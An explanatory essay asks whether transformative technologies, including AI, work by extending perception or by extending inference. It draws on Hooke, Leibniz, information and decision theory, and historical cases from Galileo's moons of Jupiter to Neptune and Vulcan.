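# Do transformative technologies extend perception or intelligence?

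## What are the two views of transformative technology?

A transformative technology is one whose effects are comparable in scale to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. People who study such changes disagree about where they come from. Some put extended perception first, and hold that a technology changes the world when it lets people detect what nobody could detect before. Others put extended intelligence first, and hold that the largest gains come from better thinking. The disagreement is at least three and a half centuries old, and it now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) as well.

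The telescope fits both descriptions. It extended perception by letting Galileo see, in 1610, four points of light beside Jupiter that no one had reported before. It also aided reasoning, because these observations gave him the premises of an argument. The points changed places from night to night but stayed close to the planet, so they were probably circling it, and therefore not everything in the heavens circled the Earth. Galileo made this argument using geometry that astronomers had known since antiquity. How much credit the lenses and the argument each deserve depends on which was harder to come by at the time.

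### Terms

A technology extends perception when it gives its users information about the world, or a kind of experience, that they could not get before. Such a technology is usually an instrument, a device that detects, measures or makes visible some feature of the world. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* (1665) describes things he saw through a microscope and could not have discovered by reasoning alone. The point of a needle, which looks perfectly sharp to the naked eye, was broad, blunt and irregular under the lens, and the edge of a razor seemed as thick as the back of a stout knife.

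An extension of intelligence lets users draw better conclusions, or make better plans, from the information they already have. At its core is inference. Arithmetic is a plain example, which the German philosopher G. W. Leibniz used in *Preface to General Science*, a fragment that probably dates from 1677. To check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105, one calculates with characters on paper instead of counting out 365 heaps of 1,677 pebbles. One can then test the result by "casting out nines", which means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. The number 1,677 gives 3 and 365 gives 5; 3 times 5 is 15, which gives 6, and 612,105 also gives 6. A mismatch would prove an error, but a match does not prove the result right, since swapping two digits leaves their total unchanged. The two factors already determine the answer, and the notation makes it practical to work out.

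Multiplication is only one skill, however. General cognitive capacity is ability that carries over to many kinds of mental task, and Leibniz wanted something that broad.

A medium is a technology for storing or transmitting what people say, show or record, such as writing, print or film. Media don't fit neatly on either side of the division. Marshall McLuhan treated them as extensions of the senses, yet a written page also holds more steps of an argument than most people can keep in their heads. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2016) discusses two pictures in *Thought as a Technology* that illustrate the difference. Doc Edgerton's high-speed photographs revealed structure in everyday events that nobody had suspected. Harry Beck's 1933 map of the London Underground sacrificed geographic accuracy to show which stations connect to which. It contains less information about London than an accurate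 map, but makes journeys easier to plan. Nielsen calls both pictures "cognitive technology", his term for things people make, internalize and then think with. But only Edgerton's photographs showed something people couldn't have worked out from what they could already see, since a patient passenger could have found Beck's connections on the old map.

### Two claims that could be false

According to the perception view, great transitions begin when a new domain becomes observable. This view would be false if a transition began among people who had only made better use of old observations. It would also be less plausible if new domains kept becoming observable and little changed as a result.

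The early microscope is a mild problem for the perception view. *A Changing Dichotomy* (Wang, 2019) recounts that Constantijn Huygens, a Dutch poet and diplomat, looked through one and called the view "another world", but adds that the instrument did not at first contribute much directly to basic physics. Physicists were still arguing about whether atoms existed at the end of the nineteenth century, and had little direct evidence until Jean Perrin's measurements of 1907 to 1909, which relied on watching granules jiggle under a microscope. Physics is only one science, and Hooke saw pores and cells as soon as he examined slices of cork. Still, if a new domain can be open for more than two centuries before observations in it settle a question, the word "begin" needs a time limit. Otherwise, any later success could count in the perception view's favor.

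The phrase "new domain" has problems too. Wang ends with a 1958 objection from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who denied that the microscope reveals a separate microscopic domain. In his account, people still have only the ordinary, large-scale world, which they have learned to alter by adding a large-scale device called a microscope. The perception view can survive this objection by claiming only that users of the device get information they previously lacked. It is harder for the view to accommodate Bridgman's further argument that somebody has to give the results their significance, and that an account of knowledge that leaves this person out is incomplete. This argument counts against any version of the view that credits the lens alone for the knowledge gained.

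On the intelligence view, transitions begin when people or machines become better at thinking in general. This view would be false if a new device caused a transition among people who reasoned no better than their grandparents. Without the words "in general", every useful trick, even a better way of sharpening a plough, would count as a gain in intelligence, and no evidence could contradict the view. The perception view becomes untestable in the same way if "perceiving" includes spotting a pattern in a table of figures, because every discovery would then count as a perception.

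Both claims may also be false. Before his work with microscopes, Hooke experimented with wind power, springs and artificial ways of supplementing human muscle, according to the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford. Machines that replace muscle were a large part of the industrial revolution, and they need not give their users information or improve their reasoning.

### The past, the nature of AI and the future

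Arguments on this subject often mix claims about what caused past transitions, what AI is, and what to expect next, but each claim needs its own evidence.

There is little evidence for the historical claim. Transformative technology is defined by comparison with two revolutions, and the telescope did not by itself produce a change on that scale. It is relevant only because instruments helped create modern science, which in turn helped create modern industry. A writer who goes straight from Galileo's lenses to the causes of great transitions leaves out how science contributed to industry.

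The claim about AI concerns how to classify it. Pasquinelli and Joler (2020), in *The Nooscope manifested*, argue that machine learning is an instrument of "knowledge magnification", not an alien mind. They compare the training data to the object under observation, the learning algorithm to the instrument, and the statistical model to the resulting picture, with distortions like those of an imperfect lens. Venkatesh Rao similarly compares AI to a camera. Pasquinelli and Joler's examples are image recognition, translation and self-driving cars, so their argument may not apply to later systems. They also use the language of sight loosely, because finding a correlation in data that somebody has already collected means drawing a conclusion from information at hand, which is inference. Even if they are entirely right about machine learning, their argument does not show what caused the industrial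 revolution.

Forecasts about AI are separate from claims about what drove past transitions. The best-known forecast on the intelligence side is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines that improve machine intelligence cause ever faster improvement. Someone who believes that every earlier transition came from new perception could still accept Good's forecast, on the ground that thinking machines have no precedent. It is also possible to believe that intelligence has always driven history but doubt that any present machine has enough of it to matter. Anyone arguing from the past to the future must also assume, at least, that AI belongs to the class of things that mattered before and that this class will keep mattering in the same way.

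### From lenses to computers

Hooke's preface to *Micrographia* is an early and unusually full statement of the case for perception. It lists the faults of the senses, memory and reason. The senses fail because many objects are out of proportion to the sense organs, or because people misperceive what does reach them. People forget useful things and remember trivial ones. Reason builds on both the senses and memory, so it inherits their mistakes. Hooke therefore wanted to start by repairing the senses with instruments, which he called "artificial Organs" added to the natural ones. He expected devices for hearing, smell, taste and touch as well, and reported that someone had already heard a whisper from a furlong away, about 200 metres. He thought natural science had too long been "a work of the Brain and the Fancy", and that reforming it required "a sincere Hand, and a faithful Eye" more than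 imagination or depth of contemplation.

Read on their own, these lines suggest that thinking is plentiful and observation scarce. But Hooke goes on to say that memory needs rules about what to store and how to arrange it in tables, and that reason needs a discipline of its own. He thought disciplining reason was the most hazardous part of the enterprise, because trying to enlarge knowledge can make it less certain and trying to make it certain can narrow it. Both remedies are methods, which a lens can't supply. Hooke then joins the faculties in a circuit that runs from the hands and eyes through memory to reason and back, like the circulation of the blood, and he warns that one weak link endangers the whole. In modern terms, he treats observation and reasoning as complements, since more of one is of little use without the other. His preface is good evidence that a leading experimenter of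 1665 thought observation was the neglected part, but much weaker evidence that perception always comes first.

Leibniz blamed the same history of fruitless dispute on notation. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Louis Couturat, 2012 translation) repeats a story he was fond of, in which the scholar Casaubon is shown the hall of the Sorbonne where learned men had disputed for centuries and asks what they had concluded. Leibniz thought mathematicians did better because they could expose a false theorem with a calculation that costs only ink and paper, whereas experiments are expensive in physics and impossible in metaphysics. His remedy was the "universal characteristic", a written language whose signs would express all human thoughts as exactly as numerals express numbers. Its rules would turn reasoning on any subject into a kind of calculation, so that two people who disagreed could work out on paper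 who was right.

Many existing signs already stood directly for ideas, but Couturat explains that Leibniz found hieroglyphs and chemists' symbols inadequate because they represent things without helping anyone reason about them. His models were numerals and algebra. Arabic numerals name the same numbers as Roman numerals but show more clearly how a number is built up, which makes them easier to calculate with, even in the head. Leibniz also credited his advances in mathematics to his search for suitable symbols. These examples show that a change of notation alone can improve inference, but they all come from mathematics, and Leibniz wanted to establish his claim for every subject open to reason.

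Near the end of the *Preface*, Leibniz writes that the finished language would exalt reason no less than the telescope perfects vision. In another passage, which Pasquinelli and Joler quote, he goes further and says the new instrument would surpass the microscope and telescope as far as reason surpasses eyesight. This is nearly the strongest form of the intelligence view, because it claims that the instrument would extend a general capacity and ranks it above instruments that extend sight. The ranking assumes that reason is the nobler faculty, and it compares instruments already in use with one that Leibniz never completed. Pasquinelli and Joler borrow his optical analogy but reject his conclusion and deny that anyone can settle controversies by computation.

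Leibniz put a limit on the project that later enthusiasts have not always kept. Three times in the *Preface* he adds the words *ex datis*, "from what is given", because reasoning always needs some experience as its basis. Given that experience, the characteristic would let people extract everything that anyone could ever extract from it, settle on the most probable conclusion where the evidence fell short, and identify which experiments remained to be done. "And that is all that reason can do," he writes. This brings him much closer to Hooke than the boast about eyesight suggests, since both men describe moving back and forth between observation and reasoning and differ over which most needs repair. Hooke was also receptive to artificial languages. In a letter of 1679 or 1680 that Couturat cites, Leibniz noted how highly Hooke prized John Wilkins's language, and promised something as far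 above it as the signs of algebra are above those of chemistry.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the hope for an instrument of reason shifted to the computer. Nielsen credits J. C. R. Licklider, Douglas Engelbart (who wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect*), Alan Kay and others with a vision of computers as devices that augment human beings. Augmentation often means what Nielsen calls cognitive outsourcing. For example, a person asks a search engine for the distance to the Moon and gets a figure, but is no better at thinking than before. Nielsen is more interested in the other kind of augmentation, tools that change which thoughts a person can have.

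Nielsen's worked example is a particle moving along a line. Textbooks express the conservation of its energy as ½mv² + U(x) = constant, where m is the particle's mass, v its speed and U(x) its potential energy at position x. As U(x) rises, less energy remains for motion, and the particle must turn back where U(x) equals the constant, because its speed there is zero. A student has to solve for that point, but a physicist who pictures the energy as a surface can see it as a slope too high for the particle to climb. The equation and the surface contain the same information, and the surface only makes the turning point easier to infer. Nielsen built a prototype that displays the surface on a screen, and several physicists told him that they already thought about motion this way, which is decent evidence about how experts reason. He calls the prototype a rough sketch and does not test whether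 it would help beginners reason better.

The intelligence view covers both augmentation, in which people think better, and outsourcing, in which machines think for them, but treats the two as equivalent. Gains from augmentation can grow only as fast as people learn to use the new tools, whereas gains from outsourcing don't have this limit but may leave users with good conclusions they cannot follow. Good's forecast requires machines that do the thinking themselves, so a past transition that came from better-equipped human minds would be weak evidence for it.

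## How can better perception be told apart from better thinking?

Leibniz's phrase *ex datis* suggests a test. If people receive the same information but use it better, any improvement in their conclusions or plans is an extension of intelligence. If they reason as before but receive better information, any improvement is an extension of perception. Real technologies often change both at once, so the test is usually a thought experiment, but in simple cases one can calculate how much each change helps.

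### Nine weak readings and one good one

Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at first, and a sensor gives readings that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Someone who has nine readings but uses only one will be right 60% of the time. The best use of all nine is to go with the majority, which is right when at least five of the readings are. The probability of that is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9,k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ, or about 73%, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose which k readings are right.

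When both answers start out equally likely and the readings are equally reliable, the answer most readings favor is always the more probable one. No rule can do better than choosing it, so a genius will be right 73% of the time, the same as a careful clerk. But anyone who trusts a single reading from a 90% accurate sensor will be right 90% of the time. Matching that would take about forty of the weak readings, all of them counted.

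The 73% ceiling depends on everything the user knows, including what they learned before the readings arrived. Someone who remembers that the answer to such questions is usually yes, or that the sensor fails in damp weather, can sometimes do better with the same nine readings. The test has to hold this background knowledge fixed too, because otherwise extra knowledge would look like better thinking.

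### What information is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by comparing two payoffs: the best a person can expect after seeing a signal, and the best they can expect without it. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) write the difference as

V = E[max E(u | s)] − max E(u)

where u is the payoff, s is the signal, and each maximum is over the available actions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, guessing blind earns 0.5 on average. One weak reading is then worth 0.1, all nine are worth 0.23, and one reading from the good sensor is worth 0.4.

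The formula assumes that the user always takes the best action the signal allows, so V is the most anyone could gain from the signal. The person who consults only one of the nine weak readings gains 0.1 out of a possible 0.23, and better thinking could add the remaining 0.13.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision maker should always prefer collecting free evidence to ignoring it. The basic reason is that the decision maker can look at the evidence and still act as they would have without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to evidence that is itself uncertain.

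These proofs assume that people revise their beliefs correctly and that looking takes no time, effort or money. A doctor who misreads scans may do worse with a scanner than without one, so the theorem does not show that every new instrument helps its users.

### When is one source better than another?

The value of a signal also depends on the decision at hand. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied a way of ranking experiments that does not depend on the decision. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets the user match any pattern of expected losses that the other allows. For questions with two possible answers, he proved that this holds exactly when one could imitate the poorer experiment by adding noise to the results of the better one, which economists call "garbling". Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*,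 gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

The 90% sensor outranks a single 60% reading in this sense, because reversing its answer at random three times in eight would make it right 0.9 × 5/8 + 0.1 × 3/8 of the time, which is exactly 60%. Forgetting a reading also counts as garbling. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* compares one reading from a 75% sensor with two, and points out that the single reading is the pair with one forgotten. The second reading doesn't improve a yes-or-no guess that starts at even odds, because it either agrees with the first, which leaves the guess unchanged, or cancels it out, which returns the user to even odds. But when the two agree, the user can be 90% confident, and some decisions need that much confidence.

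Neither the nine weak readings nor the single good one outranks the other. Suppose someone can decline a bet on the answer or take it, winning $100 if right and losing $1,200 if wrong. The bet is worth taking only at better than about 92% confidence, which the single good reading never provides. The nine weak readings provide it when at least eight of them agree, which happens about 7% of the time and makes them worth about $2.50 on average. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) explains that such pairs are common because Blackwell's ranking requires everyone to agree on which source is better, whatever their preferences or the decision they face.

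"Better perception" therefore often has to mean better for some purpose. The most important exception here is an instrument added to the senses people already have. A person with a telescope can always put it down, so eyes and telescope together are at least as informative as eyes alone for any decision. An instrument that replaces an older one may be less informative for some decisions.

### A limit on processing

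Information theory has a more general version of the 73% ceiling. The mutual information between a signal and its source is the amount by which seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about the source, on average, measured in bits. A yes-or-no question at even odds starts with one bit of uncertainty. One weak reading removes 0.03 bits, nine together remove 0.23, and the good reading removes 0.53. According to the data-processing inequality, if Y is a signal about X, and Z is computed from Y alone, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does:

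I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

But processing can easily lose information. A count of the yes readings keeps all 0.23 bits, because their order doesn't matter. Reporting only which side won keeps just 0.16 bits, because it drops the margin that the bettor needs.

The words "from Y alone" matter because a program can also draw on information from elsewhere. For example, software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate may use what it has learned about the shapes of digits. The sharpened picture can then be a better guide to the plate than the blurred one by itself, but the extra information came from other photographs.

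### A number and its factors

In the opposite case, there is nothing left to observe. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes and determines both, so in the information-theoretic sense, anyone who has seen it has all the information about its factors. Most people still cannot say what they are. One way to find out is to divide by each prime in turn, which works on the twenty-third try. Another is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The second method takes less work, though both start from the same information.

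No known method lets an ordinary computer factor a published number hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time if the factors are well chosen. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on this difficulty, though nobody has proved that the problem must be hard. Finding a fast method would be a pure gain in inference. Reading the factors off a sheet of paper on the owner's desk, as a thief might, would be a gain in observation. Either kind of gain can remove the same ignorance, and the test classifies a gain by how it came about, whatever its subject.

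### Information that a limited thinker can use

Mutual information treats an encrypted message and its plain text as equally informative, because someone with unlimited computation could turn one into the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for observers who cannot. They begin with a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to run. Usable information is the improvement in the observer's best prediction of Y when the observer is shown X:

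I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Each H is the lowest average surprise that any method in V achieves. Surprise is the logarithm of one over the probability the method gave to what happened. If V contains every possible method, the measure equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an observer can take in only the first number on a page. A page with the nine readings gives that observer 0.03 bits of usable information about the answer. If a clerk writes the number of yes readings at the top, the observer gets 0.23 bits, although the page as a whole is no more informative about the answer than before. Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA encryption. Someone who can only read ordinary language gets almost no usable information from an intercepted message until it is decrypted.

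They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that nothing is violated, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. This description is better, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which decryption doesn't change. Usable information is also an average, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which suggests a particular language model as a possible observer, notes that the value for a single input can be negative. This means that the model would have predicted better by ignoring that input.

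Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. From all the programs that can model the data within the time limit, they pick the one that minimizes the program's own length plus the bits still needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the "epiplexity", or learnable structure. The remaining bits are the part that looks random to this observer.

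Finzi and colleagues' cellular-automaton experiment shows that a model can be given all the information that determines an outcome and still fail to learn to predict it. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule that updates each cell according to its own state and its neighbors'. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under all three rules, the first row completely determines the last, just as a number determines its factors. The models learned rule 15 almost at once because its pattern is simple, but they made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, which produced far more learnable structure than the other two.

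They make a similar argument about AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. The rules already determine the best moves, but finding them takes an enormous amount of computation, and AlphaZero's network ends up storing megabytes of information about them. Classical information theory has no good way to count this as learning. Computation can create usable information about chess because the rules determine the best moves, but no amount of self-play would let AlphaZero work out who won yesterday's tournament.

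Epiplexity is less useful for comparing technologies. Finzi and colleagues say that it does not measure whether the structure a model has found is relevant to a given task. Their simpler method of estimating it is also not rigorous and usually gives figures several times larger than their other method, though the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

The test must therefore hold total information fixed, as measured by mutual information. If it held usable information fixed instead, a pocket calculator would count as an instrument of perception, because it gives its owner new usable information.

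### Spectacles, a scanner, a table and a map

Spectacles extend perception, leaving aside whether seeing through a lens is itself a kind of inference. An eye that cannot focus mixes light from neighboring points before the retina registers it. This is a garbling in Blackwell's sense, and later thought cannot fully undo it. A lens prevents the mixing without changing how the wearer reasons. However, the information is usually new only to the wearer. A long-sighted scholar could ask a student to read the page aloud, but nobody could have told Hooke what he saw through his microscope.

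A CT scanner extends both perception and thinking. It sends X-rays through the body from many directions, measures how much each beam weakens, and has a computer work out the density at each point inside. A square of four cells shows both parts. Suppose beams through the top and bottom rows give totals of 3 and 7, and beams down the left and right columns give 4 and 6. The cells could be 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, but 0 and 3 above 4 and 3 fits equally well. More thought cannot settle which is right, but another measurement can, because a fifth beam from top left to bottom right gives 5 in the first case and 3 in the second. After that the answer takes only arithmetic, but a real scan involves so many beams that no doctor could do the arithmetic by hand, and a doctor can do very little with the readings until the computer has done it.

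A statistical table extends intelligence for someone who already has the records. If a hospital clerk sorts ten years of deaths by ward and month, the table contains less information than the ledgers, since it drops the names and exact dates. It may still show that one ward is much more dangerous in winter, which anyone could in principle have worked out from the ledgers. The same table gives new information to a health official in another city who has never seen the ledgers. Unlike the clerk's table, a census requires somebody to go out and collect the information first.

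Whether a map extends perception also depends on who is using it and what information they already have. A map shows a traveler who has never visited a region where the river is, which the traveler could not have deduced. The surveyor who measured the region already has that information in a notebook, so for the surveyor the map mainly makes it easier to plan a route.

### Why mixed cases don't make the distinction empty

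Improving both the sensor and how it is used shows which of their effects can be separated. Each entry here is the chance of correctly answering the original yes-or-no question.

| | Uses one reading | Uses all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading right 60% of the time | 60% | 73% |
| Each reading right 90% of the time | 90% | 99.9% |

Going from the top left of the table to the bottom right gains about 40 percentage points. If better use comes first, it adds 13 points and the sensors add 27. If the sensors come first, they add 30 and better use adds 10. Because the split depends on the order, no single percentage of a scanner's value can be attributed to perception. But each step in the table has a definite size and changes only one thing. The distinction between perception and thinking is still meaningful here because either can easily be varied without the other.

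A more serious difficulty is that, over long periods, thinking and observation improve each other. A good thinker chooses better things to observe. Leibniz expected his language to show which experiments remained to be done, and a test that holds information fixed leaves out this benefit. Observation can also improve reasoning, as when a measurement exposes a flaw in a method that everyone trusted. The test works well for a single decision or a discovery with a known date, but over a century of science it will miss some of what perception and thinking contributed to each other.

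### What each view predicts

If the perception view is right, the best reasoners just before a transition would have failed even with every existing observation and unlimited time, while people of ordinary ability would have succeeded with the new instrument. Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons fits this pattern. Naked-eye tables of Jupiter's position did not record how its moons moved from night to night, so no amount of reasoning from the tables could have revealed those movements.

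The intelligence view predicts that the necessary information was already available, perhaps for generations, and that progress began when people found better ways to use it. Because intelligence is a general capacity, progress should also speed up in several unrelated fields at about the same time, including some that had no new instruments.

Historians can look for these patterns by giving the old records to someone who reasons better and seeing how far they get. However, a modern analyst who finds a discovery hidden in old tables usually knows what to look for, which is information the tables' original owners lacked. The experiment is easier to control with machines, because researchers can fix the data a system learns from and increase only its computation. On the intelligence view, gains should continue across many subjects, while on the perception view they should level off until somebody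 measures something new. Chess and factoring are not useful tests, because the rules of chess and the number to be factored already determine every answer.

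## Do telescopes and microscopes extend sight or inference?

Early users of telescopes and microscopes often wrote down what they saw before deciding what it meant, so historians can separate the new information from the reasoning about it more easily than with most other technologies.

### Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus

On 7 January 1610 Galileo saw three small stars near Jupiter, two to the east of it and one to the west, and took them for background stars. The next night all three were to the west. According to the tables Jupiter was moving westward and should have left them on its eastern side, so he first thought the tables were wrong. On 10 January he saw only two stars, both to the east. Jupiter could hardly have swung back and forth like that, so he decided the stars were moving, and on 13 January he saw a fourth.

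Galileo saw these dots of light and concluded that they were circling Jupiter, which also explained why one or two of them sometimes went missing. Even in his own records, it is hard to completely separate what he saw from what he concluded. *A Sharper Image* (Stern, 2020) cites an analysis of the blur in his telescopes, which should have kept him from making out a moon within about two and a half Jupiter radii of the planet's edge. One of his drawings seems to show a moon closer than that, so he may have drawn it partly where he expected it to be.

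Some of Galileo's contemporaries doubted that the dots were real. Cesare Cremonini, a philosopher at Padua, complained that looking through "those glasses" confused his head, perhaps because the image was blurry. The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius joked that one would have to build a spyglass that first created the moons and then showed them. Stern argues that Clavius's suspicion was reasonable for its time, since most available books on optics taught readers how to make illusions with lenses and mirrors. Clavius and his colleagues saw the moons for themselves before the end of the year.

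In May 1611 the mathematician Luca Valerio gave an argument for trusting the telescope that requires no knowledge of optics. The same telescope, pointed the same way at the same planet, shows three dots to the west and one to the east on one evening and a very different arrangement on another. He reasoned that an unchanging cause can't produce changing effects, so the changes must come from the sky. The argument leaves out the air and the observer's eye, which also vary from night to night, but neither would make four dots keep regular periods. Kepler instead explained geometrically how lenses bend light, to persuade, as he put it, the incredulous.

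Later in 1610 Galileo turned to Venus, which to the naked eye is only a bright point. Through the telescope it was at first small and round, then half lit, and finally a large, thin crescent. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it could appear as a crescent but never as the nearly full disc Galileo saw, which ruled that system out. Galileo correctly concluded that Venus circles the Sun, but the phases don't show that the Earth does too. Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer, had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. His system predicts exactly the same phases as Copernicus's, so more observations of them could never have decided between the two.

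### Leeuwenhoek's microbes

Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, reported tiny living things in lake water in 1674 and much smaller ones, including bacteria, in 1676. He needed little inference to judge them alive, because he could see them moving by themselves. But Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch and others did not establish that microbes cause disease until the 1860s to 1880s.

The delay was not for want of the idea, since the English physician Benjamin Marten suggested in 1720 that minute creatures caused tuberculosis. He had no way of checking. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter he published in 1983, gives reasons that have a lot to do with the instruments. Leeuwenhoek made a separate lens for each specimen and probably owed his results to a secret way of lighting it, which he seems never to have taught anyone. Other people's microscopes smeared each point of the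 specimen and surrounded it with false color, and few tried to cure the color because Newton had written that it was impossible. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were still debating whether certain globules belonged to living matter or to the instrument. (They belonged to the instrument.)

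Hacking judges that people found few truly memorable facts with a microscope until after 1860. He credits much of the change to aniline dyes, because most living matter is transparent and the dyes made microbes visible. If he is right, much of the two-century delay is consistent with the perception view, because a little of the microscopic world had become visible in the 1670s, but most people could then see almost none of it.

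But dyes could not show what the microbes did. Rod-shaped bacteria in the blood of a sheep with anthrax might be the cause of the disease or a product of it, and a sharper image would look the same either way. In 1876 Koch grew the rods outside the body for several generations, then used them to give healthy mice the disease. Designing that experiment took reasoning, though the design would have been useless to someone who couldn't see the rods. Some of the practical benefit didn't even require identifying a microbe. In the 1850s John Snow traced cholera to drinking water by comparing deaths among the customers of two London water companies.

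### Eight arcminutes

Tycho, who died in 1601, never used a telescope. He measured the positions of planets to within one or two arcminutes using large sighting instruments and the naked eye. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about thirty arcminutes across. Ptolemy had claimed an accuracy of about ten arcminutes.

Kepler inherited Tycho's records and tried to fit an orbit to Mars. He began with a circle centered some way from the Sun and had the planet move at a steady angular rate as seen from a third point, a device he took from Ptolemy. He adjusted the center and the third point until the circle fitted four of Tycho's observations, which by his own account took about seventy attempts. The resulting orbit gave the direction of Mars to within about two arcminutes, but it put the planet at the wrong distances. When he moved the center to correct the distances, the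 directions were off by up to eight arcminutes, roughly a quarter of the Moon's width.

Kepler decided that an observer as careful as Tycho could not have been that far off, and gave up the model. Several years later he arrived at an ellipse, which he published in 1609. The ellipse for Mars is less than half a percent narrower than a circle.

If Kepler's records had been only as accurate as Ptolemy's, he would have had no reason to reject a circular orbit. The mismatch between the circle and the data would have been smaller than the errors he expected, and more thought would not have helped. But Tycho had the more accurate measurements for years, and neither he nor his assistants found the ellipse. The discovery required both accurate observations and Kepler's reasoning.

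Tycho measured the same planets people had always observed, but more precisely. His instruments extended perception without making a new domain observable, so his case is awkward for the version of the perception view that counts only new domains.

### Uranus, Neptune and Vulcan

On 13 March 1781 William Herschel, a musician in Bath who built his own telescopes, noticed a star that looked like a small disc. He raised the magnification from 227 to 460 and then to 932. The disc grew in proportion, which stars do not do. Four nights later it had moved. Herschel reported it as a comet. Other astronomers calculated its path, found a nearly circular orbit about twice as far from the Sun as Saturn's, and recognized that it was a planet.

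Uranus is the standard example of a planet discovered by looking, and the example is mostly a fair one. Yet John Flamsteed had listed it as a star in 1690, and Pierre Le Monnier recorded it several times in January 1769, when it was almost stationary in the sky. Anyone who compared the catalogues carefully enough could have noticed that a star was no longer where Flamsteed had put it. That information was available for ninety years, but Herschel's better mirror made it unnecessary to compare catalogues.

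Those old records turned out to be useful for something else. Together with newer observations they covered more than a century, and no orbit would fit them all. By 1845 Uranus was about two arcminutes from its predicted place. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge independently supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Astronomers were used to calculating the pull of a known body, but now they had to work backward from the pull to the body. There were too many unknowns, so both men began by guessing the distance from a pattern in the spacing of the other planets, which put it at about 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin received a letter from Le Verrier, pointed his telescope and found Neptune the same night, within a degree of the predicted place. (The guess about the distance was poor, since the true figure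 is about 30, but over the decades that mattered it had little effect on the direction.)

Galileo's telescope was already good enough to show Neptune. He drew the planet near Jupiter in the winter of 1612–13 but took it for a star. James Challis recorded it twice from Cambridge in August 1846, while searching for it, but failed to recognize it because he had not yet compared his notes. Galle had a new star chart, and the planet was the object that was not on it. So astronomers had mainly lacked a reason to look in one place. Le Verrier gave them one by calculating from existing records. This was a clear gain in inference, although the records had taken generations of observers to collect.

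Le Verrier then used the same reasoning on Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun slowly shifts, and in 1859 he calculated that the pull of the known planets left about 38 arcseconds of this motion per century unexplained. Later astronomers put the figure at 43. He proposed another unseen planet, or a swarm of smaller bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote that he had watched a dark spot cross the Sun's disc. Le Verrier visited him and believed him, and the planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers reported further sightings for two decades, some during the total eclipse of 1878. Vulcan does not exist, and in 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without it.

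Le Verrier's reasoning seems as sound in 1859, when he predicted Vulcan, as in 1846, when he predicted Neptune. In both cases the data showed that something was missing from the calculation, but not whether it was a planet or a flaw in Newton's law of gravity. Somebody had to look, and observation was also unreliable, because several people who expected to see Vulcan reported seeing it. Einstein finally settled the question without a new instrument, by applying a better theory to an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that had been on record for more than half a century. If Neptune is evidence for the intelligence view, Einstein's treatment of Mercury is at least as good, though Vulcan shows that a fine inference from sound data can still be false.

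### Do people see through microscopes?

All of this assumes that Galileo and Leeuwenhoek observed the things they described. Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, restricts observation to what people can perceive without instruments. He defends constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only at theories that are right about observable things, so a scientist can accept and use a theory while staying agnostic about the rest. Jupiter's moons count as observable because a traveler could go there and look. Paramecia, which are single-celled pond creatures, don't count as observable because nobody can shrink to their size.

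Wang recounts that the physicist Ernst Mach would ask anyone who spoke to him of atoms, "Have you seen one?" Microscopes now produce pictures of individual atoms, which would satisfy most people but not van Fraassen. He suggests thinking of a microscope as an engine that creates new phenomena, and compares its image to a rainbow, which he calls a "public hallucination". Two people see a rainbow in different places, and there is no colored arch in either, but they aren't imagining it, because cameras record rainbows too and the angle is always 42 degrees. A reflection of a tree in water differs in that anyone can look at the tree itself and check how the two are related. People can't check a paramecium against its microscope image this way, so they postulate how the two are related.

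Grover Maxwell made an older argument for the other side. He considered a series of cases, from looking through a window pane to using spectacles, binoculars and ever stronger microscopes, and found no place to draw a line. Feser (2026) also starts his reply to van Fraassen with an ordinary object, a martini glass through which he could see his bookshelf, though only obscurely where there was still liquid. Van Fraassen answers arguments from a continuum by saying that almost every distinction has a vague boundary and is still real. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why this particular boundary should decide what people believe.

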